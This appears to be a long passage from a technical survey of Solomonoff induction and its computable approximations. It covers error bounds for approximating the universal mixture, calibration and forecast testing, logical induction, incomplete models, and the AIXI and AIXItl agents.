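The construction needs environments that are about as improbable as their own opening stretch. Li and Teng use sequences that begin with m ones, a zero and m bits that no short program can produce, and then continue with zeros forever. For m = 8, one such sequence might be

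11111111 0 01101000 00000000…

The ones indicate how many irregular bits will follow, so no opening is the beginning of another, and the mixture gives each a probability of about 2^(−K). Every m has a suitable environment, so there are infinitely many. The sequence becomes trivial after its opening, but ρ treats thousands of zeros in a row as unpredictable.

In each of these environments, some predictor within η of the mixture fails this badly. But no single predictor can fail this badly in all of them, because each failure uses up part of the same η.

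Such a predictor is contrived, but secure cryptography would produce the same effect in an ordinary fast predictor. The outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a 2,000-bit program have a total weight of about 2^(−2000) in the mixture, summed over all seeds. Failing completely on the first million output bits therefore adds only about 10^(−596) bits to a fast predictor's η. Neither training nor testing on samples from the mixture would reveal this failure.

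### Common environments and neglected families

The result is different, however, when the error is averaged over environments according to their weights. Li and Teng prove that ρ's average error then equals the mixture's plus the expected sum of the squared gaps between the two predictors, and that this expected sum is at most 0.7η. For η = 0.01, ρ's average error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.007.

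The proof uses a basic fact about averages. Suppose two environments are equally probable after the data so far, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the next bit being 1. The mixture assigns 0.7, and its average squared gap from the two environments' probabilities is 0.04. If ρ assigns 0.6, its squared gaps are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. The difference is 0.01, the square of the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. Adding up such differences over all steps and histories gives the theorem.

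The two results are consistent because an error of 10,000 in an environment with a weight of one in a million adds only 0.01 to the average. Averaging the first bound doesn't prove the second result, because each of the infinitely many environments would contribute w × η/w = η to the sum. The average result holds when error is measured by squared gaps or log loss, but Li and Teng give a counterexample for another common measure, squared gaps between the square roots of the probabilities. Under that measure, the average excess can be of order √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

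Li and Teng say this difference explains why strong benchmark averages can occur alongside poor results on unusual tasks. A benchmark usually averages over many tasks, so the score can be high even when a few rare tasks go badly wrong. This explanation applies to language models only to the extent that their training data can be treated as samples from a mixture of environments, and nobody knows the mixture's weights.

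Most users care about neither a single environment nor the whole prior. Suppose the environments that a user meets follow different weights, and no environment's new weight is more than C times its old one. Li and Teng show that the average excess error, compared with the ideal mixture for the new weights, is at most

0.7 × (√(log₂ C) + √(C·η))²,

which is of order log C + C·η. With C = 1, this is the average-case result again. Concentrating all the new weight on one environment makes C equal to 1/w and gives the worst case. A family of tasks that makes up one thousandth of the prior lies in between. With C = 1,000 and η = 0.01, the bound is about 28, however rare each task within the family may be.

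A possible remedy is to give an important family a fixed share of the training data. If the family gets 10% of the data and the predictor is within 0.01 of the new mixture, the bound for the family is about 3.2, however little weight it had before. The bound for the original environments, which make up the other 90%, is about 0.2. The same calculation applies when someone trains a model further on a new task and mixes in some of the old data to prevent forgetting.

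Li and Teng consider two other remedies. The first, which needs training tasks labelled by category, is to minimise the log loss of the worst category instead of the average. The second is to minimise the average of the squared log loss, or of a higher power, which penalises rare large losses more heavily. With the square, the term η/w shrinks to √(η/w), or from about 10,500 to about 100 in the earlier example, but this adds a term that grows like the logarithm of the sequence's length. Also, η now measures the gap in the new objective, where 0.01 may be much harder to reach.

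### Learning from a limited sample

The theorems so far take η as given, but a learner is trained on only a finite number m of sequences. Its error has three sources: the best predictor its network can represent may fall short of the mixture, training may not find that predictor, and the sample may be misleading. Li and Teng prove that, as m grows, the probability that the sample raises η noticeably above the sum of the first two errors falls exponentially.

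The expected value of η can nevertheless be infinite for every m. Suppose the data are single tosses of a fair coin, and the learner must choose between "always 0" and "1 with probability 25%". With probability 2^(−m), all the tosses in the sample are zeros, and the learner chooses "always 0". The learner's log loss is then infinite as soon as a 1 appears. Because this has a nonzero probability for every m, the expected value is infinite.

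Squared gaps can't become infinite in this way, because no gap exceeds 1. Li and Teng therefore restate their results using squared gaps to measure closeness, and show that the sample's expected contribution to the average excess also shrinks exponentially with m.

The rate can be extremely slow, however. In their proof it depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. The universal mixture gives every 20-bit string some probability, so the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−20), and the bound is uninformative until the learner has seen about eight trillion sequences. The result also covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences. Li and Teng do not establish whether it holds for longer sequences, and the transformers in the 2024 experiments failed on those.

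### Does the ideal give any guidance?

Sterkenburg objects that calling a method an approximation of the Solomonoff mixture is uninformative, because every computable method is one. For any such method, one can design a universal computer on which the programs within the length and time limits only run that method. The capped mixture on this computer is then the method itself, and raising the limits leads to a genuine universal mixture, even if the method always guesses 0.

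Sterkenburg also doubts that researchers should aim for the mixture. There are infinitely many universal mixtures, one for each universal computer, and the theory supports them all equally because each is reliable in every computable environment. Every computable approximation loses this reliability, which was the reason for admiring the mixture. He thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, which doesn't require the theory. He recommends studying what a learning method assumes and which data those assumptions suit.

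In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out that two defences of the universal mixture conflict. Defenders usually say that the choice of computer doesn't matter in the long run, because in any computable environment two universal mixtures converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. The other defence is that the mixture has computable approximations, even though no algorithm computes the mixture itself. As Sterkenburg summarises the dilemma, one can use either defence but not both, because two approximations need not converge to each other.

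Laplace's rule and the small mixture of "always 1", "alternating" and "fair coin" show how this can happen. Each counts as an approximation of some universal mixture, yet on the sequence 101010… they disagree more as data accumulate. The probability that the small mixture gives to the correct next bit approaches 1, while the probability from Laplace's rule approaches 1/2. The small mixture's probability that the alternation will continue forever also approaches 1, while Laplace's rule gives this probability zero after any amount of data.

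One could admit only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, because each computable predictor gives its own diagonal sequence probability zero. The universal mixture was meant to avoid assumptions of this kind about the world. One could also insist that one really believes the exact mixture's probabilities and uses the approximation only to report them, but it is hard to see what would make this true of a person or machine whose every forecast comes from the approximation.

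### What a fixed prior settles

The theorems of Li and Teng are the best answer to both objections. Fixing the universal computer also fixes the environments' weights, and η then ranks the approximations. "Always guess 0" no longer counts as a good approximation, because it has infinite log loss on most data from the mixture. The ranking can also be tested, although nobody can compute η for the exact mixture, since that would require the mixture's own average loss. That loss is the same for all predictors, so comparing two predictors' average log losses on the same samples shows which has the smaller η. In practice, the samples have to come from a capped mixture, because some random programs never print their next symbol.

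A fixed prior also limits the disagreement that Neth describes. If two predictors are both within 0.01 of the same mixture up to some length, the squared gaps between their forecasts add up to at most about 0.03 on average over sequences drawn from the mixture. The predictors must therefore largely agree in environments where the prior puts most of its weight. In an environment with a weight of 2^(−20), however, the sum can still be as high as about 29,000, so they may disagree widely there.

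This reply leaves open the choice of computer, which matters far more for approximations than for the exact mixture. Suppose each of two computers can imitate the other using a program of c bits. For the exact mixture, switching computers adds an error of order c. In the theorem on changed weights, C can be as large as 4^c, so the excess for an approximation can be of order c + 4^c·η. With c = 20 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 11 billion.

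The theorems also hold for any list of environments with positive weights, whether or not it includes every computable environment. For example, they could also be used to rank approximations to a mixture of a hundred weather models. They show what a predictor gains by approximating a chosen mixture more closely, but they give no reason to choose Solomonoff's mixture.

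## What can be promised if the truth is not among the hypotheses?

A predictor with limited time will often face an environment that none of its hypotheses describes, since many processes take more computation than it has time for. A mixture still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but this guarantee means little if all the hypotheses predict badly. Another kind of guarantee specifies tests that the forecasts must pass on any data, whether or not anyone can find the process that produced the data. The best-known of these tests is calibration.

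### Calibration through random choice

To measure calibration, we group the days by the forecast probability of rain. For each group, we square the difference between that probability and the share of days on which it rained. The calibration score is the average of these squares over all days, and a forecaster is calibrated if the score tends to zero as the number of days grows.

No deterministic forecaster can achieve this in every world. Dawid's reply to Oakes gives an example in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Every forecast is then off by at least 1/2, so the score never falls below 1/4. Dawid had already noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a Bayesian forecaster cannot correct for such failures without departing from the original prior.

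*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who may choose at random can be calibrated on every sequence. One simple method for forecasting rain divides the probabilities into ten equal ranges and uses only their midpoints, 5%, 15%, ..., 95%, as forecasts. A forecast has been too low if it rained more often on the days it was used than the top of its range, and too high if it rained less often than the bottom. If some forecast has been neither, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise 5% must have been too low and 95% too high, so there are two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

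Suppose the neighbours are 45% and 55%, whose ranges meet at 50%. The 45% days have had 12 more rainy days than a rate of 50% would give, and the 55% days have had 4 fewer. The forecaster announces 45% with probability 1/4 and 55% with probability 3/4, so the larger error gets the smaller probability. If it rains, the error of 12 grows by half a day if the forecast was 45%, and the error of 4 shrinks by half a day if it was 55%. If it stays dry, the changes go the other way. With these probabilities, the expected sum of the squared errors rises by 0.25 whether or not it rains.

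This sum rises by at most 1 per day on average, so after T days the ten errors add up to at most √(10T) on average. When T is 100,000, that is 1,000 days, or 1%. Narrower ranges give more exact calibration but need more data.

The method works even if an adversary who knows it chooses the weather, as long as the adversary cannot see the random choice first, but it can fail if the weather depends on the announced forecast. The method needs only a few counters, so a fast predictor can use it. More generally, *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that for each calibration test there is a polynomial-time forecasting strategy that passes it.

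Deterministic forecasters can also succeed if the test has no sharp boundaries. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 50.1% and 49.9% in the contrary weather. If the test separates the two forecasts, the frequency of rain is 0% on the 50.1% days and 100% on the 49.9% days. If the test's weights instead change gradually with the forecast, both groups of days count almost equally, and the weighted frequency of rain is about 50%. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster's "weak calibration" uses such gradual tests. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites it as a precedent.

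### Calibrated but useless

If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is perfectly calibrated, but Foster and Hart (2023) point out that a forecaster who says 50% every day is too. Both get a calibration score of zero, even though the second has missed a simple pattern.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does distinguish the two forecasters. It is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The score is the sum of the calibration score and a term for how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast, and calibration controls only the first of these.

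A forecaster can also cheat, improving its calibration score by making some of its forecasts worse. If its 80% forecasts have come true too rarely, it can announce 80% for a few events that are certain, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Logical Induction*.

A stricter test would also sort the days by the previous day's weather. The constant 50% forecast would then fail, because every dry day is followed by rain. We can keep adding such tests, which raises the question of whether some set of them could expose every forecaster who doesn't know the source.

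### Tests that require factoring

If computing time is unlimited, no finite test can reliably pass forecasters who know the true probabilities and reliably fail those who don't. Alvaro Sandroni proved this in 2003. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and, whatever the source, has at least a 95% chance of passing anyone who forecasts the true probabilities. Then some randomised method that knows nothing about the source has at least a 95% chance of passing on every sequence. Forecasting the true probabilities does this well against each source, so by a standard theorem about games, one random mixture of strategies does as well against all sources.

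The theorem does not limit the time needed to carry out that strategy. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) gives a test for which the strategy probably takes too long to be practical. The test reads the data as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. It fails a forecaster only if the list is correct and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave that list a probability below some threshold, say 5%.

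A forecaster that knows the true probabilities fails this test less than 5% of the time, because it fails only when the correct factors appear after it gave them a probability below 5%. But suppose the source multiplies two large random primes and prints the product followed by the primes. To pass, a forecaster must give the right primes a probability of at least 5%. Someone could then factor the number by drawing guesses from the forecasts, which would take at most 20 attempts on average. A fast forecaster that passed would therefore break much of today's cryptography, although the test itself runs in linear time. Knowing how the source works does not help a fast forecaster, which would have to know the primes themselves.

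Fortnow and Vohra extend the construction from factoring to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that probably includes much harder problems. They also use the diagonal argument to show that for any time limit there is a single sequence on which every forecaster within the limit eventually fails a test. The sequence contradicts the first forecaster, then the first and second in turn, then the first three, and so on. This test takes only polynomially longer to run than the forecasters that fail it.

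*Can theories be tested?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. If a polynomial-time algorithm produces the data, then an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass. If factoring is hard, the two results are compatible only if such an algorithm must generate each outcome from the public record alone. The factoring source instead stores the primes in hidden memory before it prints them, which is why an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can't pass the same tests on its data.

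### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the separate tests with one criterion that covers every pattern a polynomial-time algorithm could profit from. They call the method logical induction because they designed it for mathematical statements, whose truth is fixed but may take a long time to work out.

Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a reasoner who has not yet computed the digit needs to assign a probability to its being a 7.

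In logical induction, a slow process publishes more theorems each day. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the predictor also assigns probabilities to sentences. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone may buy or sell shares at 30 cents.

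A trader is a program that issues orders for day n after at most a polynomial number of steps in n. The size of an order may depend on the prices so far, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden change in the order. Without this restriction, a trader could make money at any price on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying one share below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. With it, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between.

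A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so its holdings are valued separately under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems still allow. A trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share per day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and each later share brings a certain profit of 50 cents.

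A trader can also profit from sentences that remain undecided. If "A or B" is a theorem, and a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents, then buying one of each costs 50 cents and pays at least $1. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices.

### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. It first lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A listed program that exceeds its limit on some day makes no trades that day. The list contains every polynomial-time trader, just as a clocked mixture covers every fast predictor.

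The program then caps each trader's losses. For each trader and each whole number b, it creates a copy with a budget of b dollars and shrinks any order that could push the copy's losses above b. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

The program then combines the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and looks for prices at which this large trader gains almost nothing. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of each one it sells, without going below $0 or above $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit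 whatever turns out to be true.

A program can't always find these prices exactly, but it can search through fractions until the possible gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars. The large trader therefore gains less than $1 over all days together. Even if all the other copies lost their entire budgets, their weighted losses would come to at most $2. One copy can thus contribute less than $3 to the total, and its own gain is less than

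3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

For trader 20 with a budget of $10, the limit on gains is about $3.2 billion. The argument resembles the one for dominance, where the weight of each hypothesis limits the mixture's regret. But regret in log loss depends only on the logarithm of the weight, so a weight of 2^(−30) allows 30 bits of regret, while here it allows a gain of billions of dollars.

### What the prices learn

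Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. For each input n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program, which may take until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth such sentence on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying a share for less than, say, 99 cents, waiting for the proof, and then buying the next one.

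When no trader can predict which statements in a sequence are true, their prices approach the fraction that are true. Consider the sentences "the digit of π at position f(n) is a 7", where f grows so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. If 10% of the sentences are true, and no admissible way of selecting or weighting them changes this percentage, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. If it kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy on those days and gain 2 cents per share on average. The selections may use the market's own prices, so the digits must look random even to someone who can see the results of all the computation behind those prices.

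The same theorem gives a price of 50 cents for the bits of a pseudorandom generator, as long as they look random in this strong sense. But with one fixed seed, the prices must eventually follow the bits, because some trader has the seed built in. The theorem does not establish how soon this happens, or what the prices are before then.

The prices are also calibrated, though their average bias may not converge to zero. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on a digit that nobody can predict. A forecaster can do no better than give every statement 50%, but at the end of a block of a million true statements, about 90% or more of the statements so far have been true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore guarantee only that, in general, the average bias comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again.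 It converges to zero if a fast algorithm can determine each answer before the next forecast is due.

### Better than Solomonoff's mixture, in the limit

The price of every sentence converges, because a price that kept moving up and down would let traders buy low and sell high forever. For a sentence that the axioms can't refute, the limit is also above zero. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell toward zero, the trader would collect more and more shares, each of which might still pay $1, without ever spending more than $1.

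This also allows logical induction to predict data. One adds sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms say nothing, and lets bₙ stand for "the nth bit is 1". The limiting prices then give a probability P(x) to every string x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that

P(x) > C × M(x) for every string x,

where M is the Solomonoff mixture. No such inequality holds in the other direction. P gives a positive probability to the consistent ways of extending the axioms of arithmetic to settle every question, and M cannot do so.

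The prices in a computable market thus converge to limits that dominate the Solomonoff mixture. This doesn't conflict with the diagonal argument, because no program can compute the limiting prices. The prices on any particular day are computable, but the dominance inequality doesn't apply to them.

### No fast method and no deadline

The daily prices cannot be computable in polynomial time. Suppose a program computed them in n⁵ steps. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could run the pricing program in advance and place a fixed order to buy one share if the result is below 50 cents, and to sell one otherwise. The continuity rule allows this order because it does not depend on the published price, and the trader gains at least 50 cents on each trade. As with mixtures of time-bounded hypotheses, the market must therefore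 be slower than the traders that cannot exploit it.

The known construction is much slower than this argument requires, because it finds prices by trying one set of fractions after another. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give its running time, which depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions. They describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

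No version of the method can have a computable rate of convergence for all theorems. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a margin that the price violates after the computed day. One of the searches would always succeed, because a provable sentence has a proof and the price of an unprovable one converges to less than $1. No program can decide which sentences are provable, so no program can compute these days.

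Like learning in the limit, the criterion allows any behaviour for any finite time, so it does not by itself guarantee a user reliable forecasts by next year.

### Hypotheses about part of the data

Many environments are too complex to predict as a whole but have some simple features. For example, each even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a feature as an incomplete model, which is the set of all probability distributions that have it. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members.

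An incomplete model can also restrict probabilities without specifying them exactly. Suppose a faulty sensor replaces its reading 30% of the time with one of three symbols, chosen uniformly at random. Whatever the sensor is measuring, each symbol has a probability of at least 10%. The incomplete model contains every environment for which this holds.

Kosoy proves that, for a given list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every listed model that is true of the environment. The rest of the environment may be uncomputable and may even react to the forecasts. The proof adapts the market from logical induction, using gamblers who can profit only if the forecasts violate a true model. The convergence also holds for forecasts about later observations, such as whether a bit 1,000 places ahead will repeat the one before it. But the theorem does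 not give a rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not consider computing time.

The Solomonoff mixture M does not have this property. As Kusum recounts, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even bit repeats the previous one, but M infinitely often gives the repeated bit a probability well below 1. The odd bits depend on M's forecasts, so the sequence is not computable and M's usual guarantee does not apply. Rescaling M's forecasts to add up to 1 lets it learn all deterministic rules of this kind.

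Kusum's own theorem, from 2026, gives an explicit error bound for another version of Solomonoff's method. This version uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Suppose a computable rule sets a lower and an upper limit for the probability of a 1 at each step, and the true probabilities always respect these limits. If K is the length of a program for the rule, the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted range add up, on average, to at most

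½ (K + C) ln 2,

where C is a constant. Apart from C, this is the same as Solomonoff's bound for a fully described environment, and it holds however complex everything else is.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. The copy changes only the forecasts that the rule doesn't permit. For example, if the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 and the rule permits 0.2 to 0.6, the copy gives 0.6. The copy is one of the hypotheses, so by dominance its total advantage over the predictor is limited. When the rule is true, each correction improves the forecast on average, so there can't be many large corrections. The same method shows that the predictor passes every gradual calibration test on every sequence. The average bias converges here, even in cases like the million-statement block, because the predictor receives each bit before it forecasts the next.

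A mixture of time-bounded hypotheses can't use this proof directly. The mixture is slower than its members, so a corrected copy of it would be too slow to be one of them. A simple remedy exists when hypotheses make definite forecasts at some steps and none at others, a setting researchers call "sleeping experts". At each step, the mixture averages only the hypotheses that make a forecast and changes only their weights.

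For example, give weight 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to the rule that each even bit repeats the previous one. At odd positions, only the coin makes a forecast, so the mixture gives 1/2 and the weights stay the same. At even positions, as long as the rule holds, the mixture gives the repeated bit a probability of 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10, and so on. Its total log loss at even positions is then at most 1 bit, whatever the odd bits are. For a rule with a weight of one in a thousand, the limit is about 10 bits. This mixture takes no more computing time than an ordinary one.

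When rules only set limits, their corrections depend on the mixture's forecast, so the extra step is to find a forecast that equals the weighted average of its own corrected versions. Such a forecast always exists by continuity, as with the market prices. Kusum's argument then gives a bound of ½ ln(1/w) for a rule with weight w.

Related work applies sets of probability distributions to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks for algorithms with limited regret whenever one of the sets is correct. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner has to discover which set is correct, but only has to match the reward that the set guarantees in the worst case. This goal is easier than matching the best choice in hindsight, and it suits a hypothesis that leaves most of the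 environment unspecified.

### What each test rules out

| Requirement | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Forecasts of 30% for events that happen 60% of the time | Ignoring every pattern and forecasting the overall frequency |
| Low regret against listed predictors | Doing much worse than the best of them | Doing badly if they all do badly |
| Passing the factoring test | Giving correct factors a very low probability | Missing patterns that have nothing to do with factors |
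| No profit for polynomial-time traders | Ignoring forever a pattern that such a trader could exploit | Any errors for any finite time |
| Convergence to true incomplete models | Violating a listed rule again and again when it holds | Any forecasts where no listed rule applies |

The sequence with repeated even bits shows how much these requirements differ. If half the bits are ones, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, although every second bit is certain. Requiring low regret against complete hypotheses rules out this forecaster only if one of them gains more on the even bits than it loses on the odd ones. A trader can bet on the even bits alone, so a logical inductor must eventually learn the rule, but no one can say when. A mixture that lists the rule separately learns it with a loss fixed in advance by the rule's weight.

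## What changes when the predictor acts in the world or is part of it?

A forecaster who misjudges the weather for a year still sees the same weather as a better forecaster. An agent, which chooses actions as well as making predictions, has no such protection, because its actions affect what it observes next and what it can still achieve. The best-known extension of Solomonoff's method to agents is AIXI. In each round, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which includes a reward r. An environment is now a program that reads the actions and prints percepts, and Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, forms a mixture ξ over all such programs with the usual weights. In round k, AIXI takes the action aₖ with the highest value of

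Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | past, aₖ…aₘ).

Each Σ averages over the possible percepts, each "max" picks the best later action, and m is the last round. No program can compute this choice, because none can compute ξ.

### Programs that must prove their claims

Limiting the running time of the environments, as in a clocked mixture, produces a weak agent. The agent has to go through every combination of future actions and percepts, which takes so long that its guarantee covers only other agents that plan by the same brute force. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives chess as an example: a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

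Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, therefore puts the limits on the candidate agents. Each candidate is a program that prints an action together with a number, its claim. The claim must never exceed the total reward that ξ predicts for following this program from now on. The method has four steps:

1. Go through all strings of a chosen length l_P, check which of them are valid proofs that some program never overstates its expected reward, and keep those programs.
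2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each round, run every remaining program on the history for at most t steps. A program that has not finished gets a claim of 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the percept, and return to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program could win every round by claiming a huge expected reward, and no computation could show that the claim was too high, because the true expected reward is uncomputable. But one can approximate the best achievable value from below, much as one approximates the Solomonoff mixture. A program that runs this approximation for a fixed number of steps and claims the total reached by then provably never claims too much.

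The time limit applies only to the candidates, so an environment in ξ may be far too slow to run. Suppose a short, slow program prints the digits of π, and a longer program prints them quickly. Given a proof that both print the same digits, a candidate can count the short program's large weight towards its claim without running the short program.

Each round takes about t·2^l steps, which is about 10^39 for l = 100 and t = a billion steps per program. Checking the proofs beforehand takes about l_P²·2^(l_P) steps, or 10^307 for proofs of 1,000 bits.

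AIXItl's claim in every round is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per round, and has a proof of the required length. This guarantee is less useful for good programs that claim too little. A superb chess program that always claims 0 trivially passes the test, but AIXItl has no reason to follow it. AIXItl also switches between programs, so one program may have to continue a plan that another began. Like a clocked mixture, AIXItl is outside the class it matches, because it needs more than t steps per round. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concedes that there may be no best agent among those that keep to the limit t.

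### Irreversible errors and untried actions

Even with unlimited computation, agents have weaker guarantees than predictors. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates this with two possible environments. In one, choosing "left" in the first round brings a reward of 1 in every round, and choosing "right" brings 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Any fixed first choice therefore earns nothing in one of the two environments, and choosing at random loses half the reward on average. Over a million rounds, an agent can lose a total reward of a million, even though each environment has a very short program. A predictor that guesses a single unknown bit wrongly makes only one error and can still predict later bits correctly.

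In a second example, which has no irreversible step, exactly one of 2^20 possible codes earns a reward. An agent trying the codes one by one may make 1,048,575 wrong attempts before it finds the right one. A predictor that guesses the code one bit at a time makes at most 20 errors, because it sees the correct bit after each guess, whereas the agent learns only that the code it tried was wrong. In an environment of complexity K, an agent can therefore make on the order of 2^K errors, while a predictor would make on the order of K.

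The agent must also choose what to find out. Suppose two options each have a fixed loss of 1, 2, 3 or 4 per round, with all combinations equally likely, and the first turns out to have a loss of 2. The second has an expected loss of 2.5, so an agent that looks only one round ahead will never try it. With more than three rounds left, trying it once is better on average, because there is a 25% chance that its loss is only 1 and the agent can keep choosing it. AIXI's formula includes such calculations, but their accuracy depends on ξ. Hutter proves that ξ's forecasts converge to the true probabilities for the actions the agent actually takes. The forecasts may stay wrong forever for the other actions, which AIXI must also evaluate before it chooses.

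AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak guarantee, because if the only environments are the two in the first example, "always left" and "always right" are both Pareto optimal.

### Must a capable agent be a complex one?

Legg argues briefly that his complexity theorem carries over to agents that learn from rewards, because such an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. One can make the argument exact with an environment that shows a sequence bit by bit and gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit. Suppose an agent eventually guesses every bit correctly, for every sequence of complexity up to n. A predictor that sees only the bits can rerun the agent, reconstruct its past guesses and rewards, and output its next guess. This predictor needs only a little more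 code than the agent, so by the theorem the agent's complexity must also be at least about n.

The theorem does not apply when rewards don't depend on prediction. If pressing a button always gives a reward of 1 while a screen shows an extremely complex sequence, a trivial agent that only presses the button gets the maximum reward.

AIXItl has a short program because, apart from some fixed code, it contains only the numbers l, t and l_P. With l = 1,000, t = 10^9 and l_P = 10^6, these take about 60 bits. Like the deadline predictor, AIXItl is simple and covers many programs far longer than itself, but it is much slower than they are.

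### Opponents who predict back

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and is not part of it. A real agent is part of its environment, which may also contain other agents like it. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that programs can approximate from below. Programs cannot approximate AIXI itself in this way, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an environment containing a second AIXI agent therefore need not be among the first one's hypotheses. A mixture of time-bounded hypotheses has a similar problem, because an environment that contains a second such mixture can exceed the time limit. AIXItl avoids this problem because it limits only the candidates' running time. A second AIXItl is computable, so ξ includes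 environments that contain one. But no candidate has time to simulate that second agent step by step, since the agent uses about t·2^l steps per round.

The Solomonoff mixture could treat the agent's own actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter try this in an environment where the reward copies the action, 0 or 1. Every even bit of the history then repeats the bit before it. An adversary who chooses the actions can keep the mixture from learning this rule, unless one rescales the mixture's forecasts to add up to 1. Nobody knows whether the agent would choose such actions itself.

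A competitor has good reason to work out a forecaster's guess and do the opposite. Diagonal sequences are produced this way, and they seemed contrived because most data are not. In the game of matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time, and the matcher wins if the coins agree while the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher predicts with Laplace's rule and shows the side it expects, choosing heads when the two sides are equally likely. A mismatcher who knows this can run the same rule and show the opposite side. The matcher then loses every round, and the mismatcher's coins, which run tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, form the diagonal sequence of Laplace's rule.

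Now suppose both players predict. The matcher shows the side it expects the mismatcher to show, and the mismatcher shows the opposite of what it expects from the matcher. Each player wins exactly when its prediction is right. Each round has a loser, so one of the two predictions is always wrong, however much computing time the players have. Two deterministic players therefore can't both learn to predict each other. If each tries to simulate the other completely, neither ever moves, because each simulation contains a simulation of the player running it.

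Both players can be right only if they predict probabilities. If each tosses a fair coin, each can correctly expect the other to show heads with probability 1/2. Heads and tails are then equally good choices, so neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. But Bayesian reasoning alone does not lead players there. A player who finds both sides equally good might show heads every time, which the opponent would soon exploit.

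### The grain of truth problem

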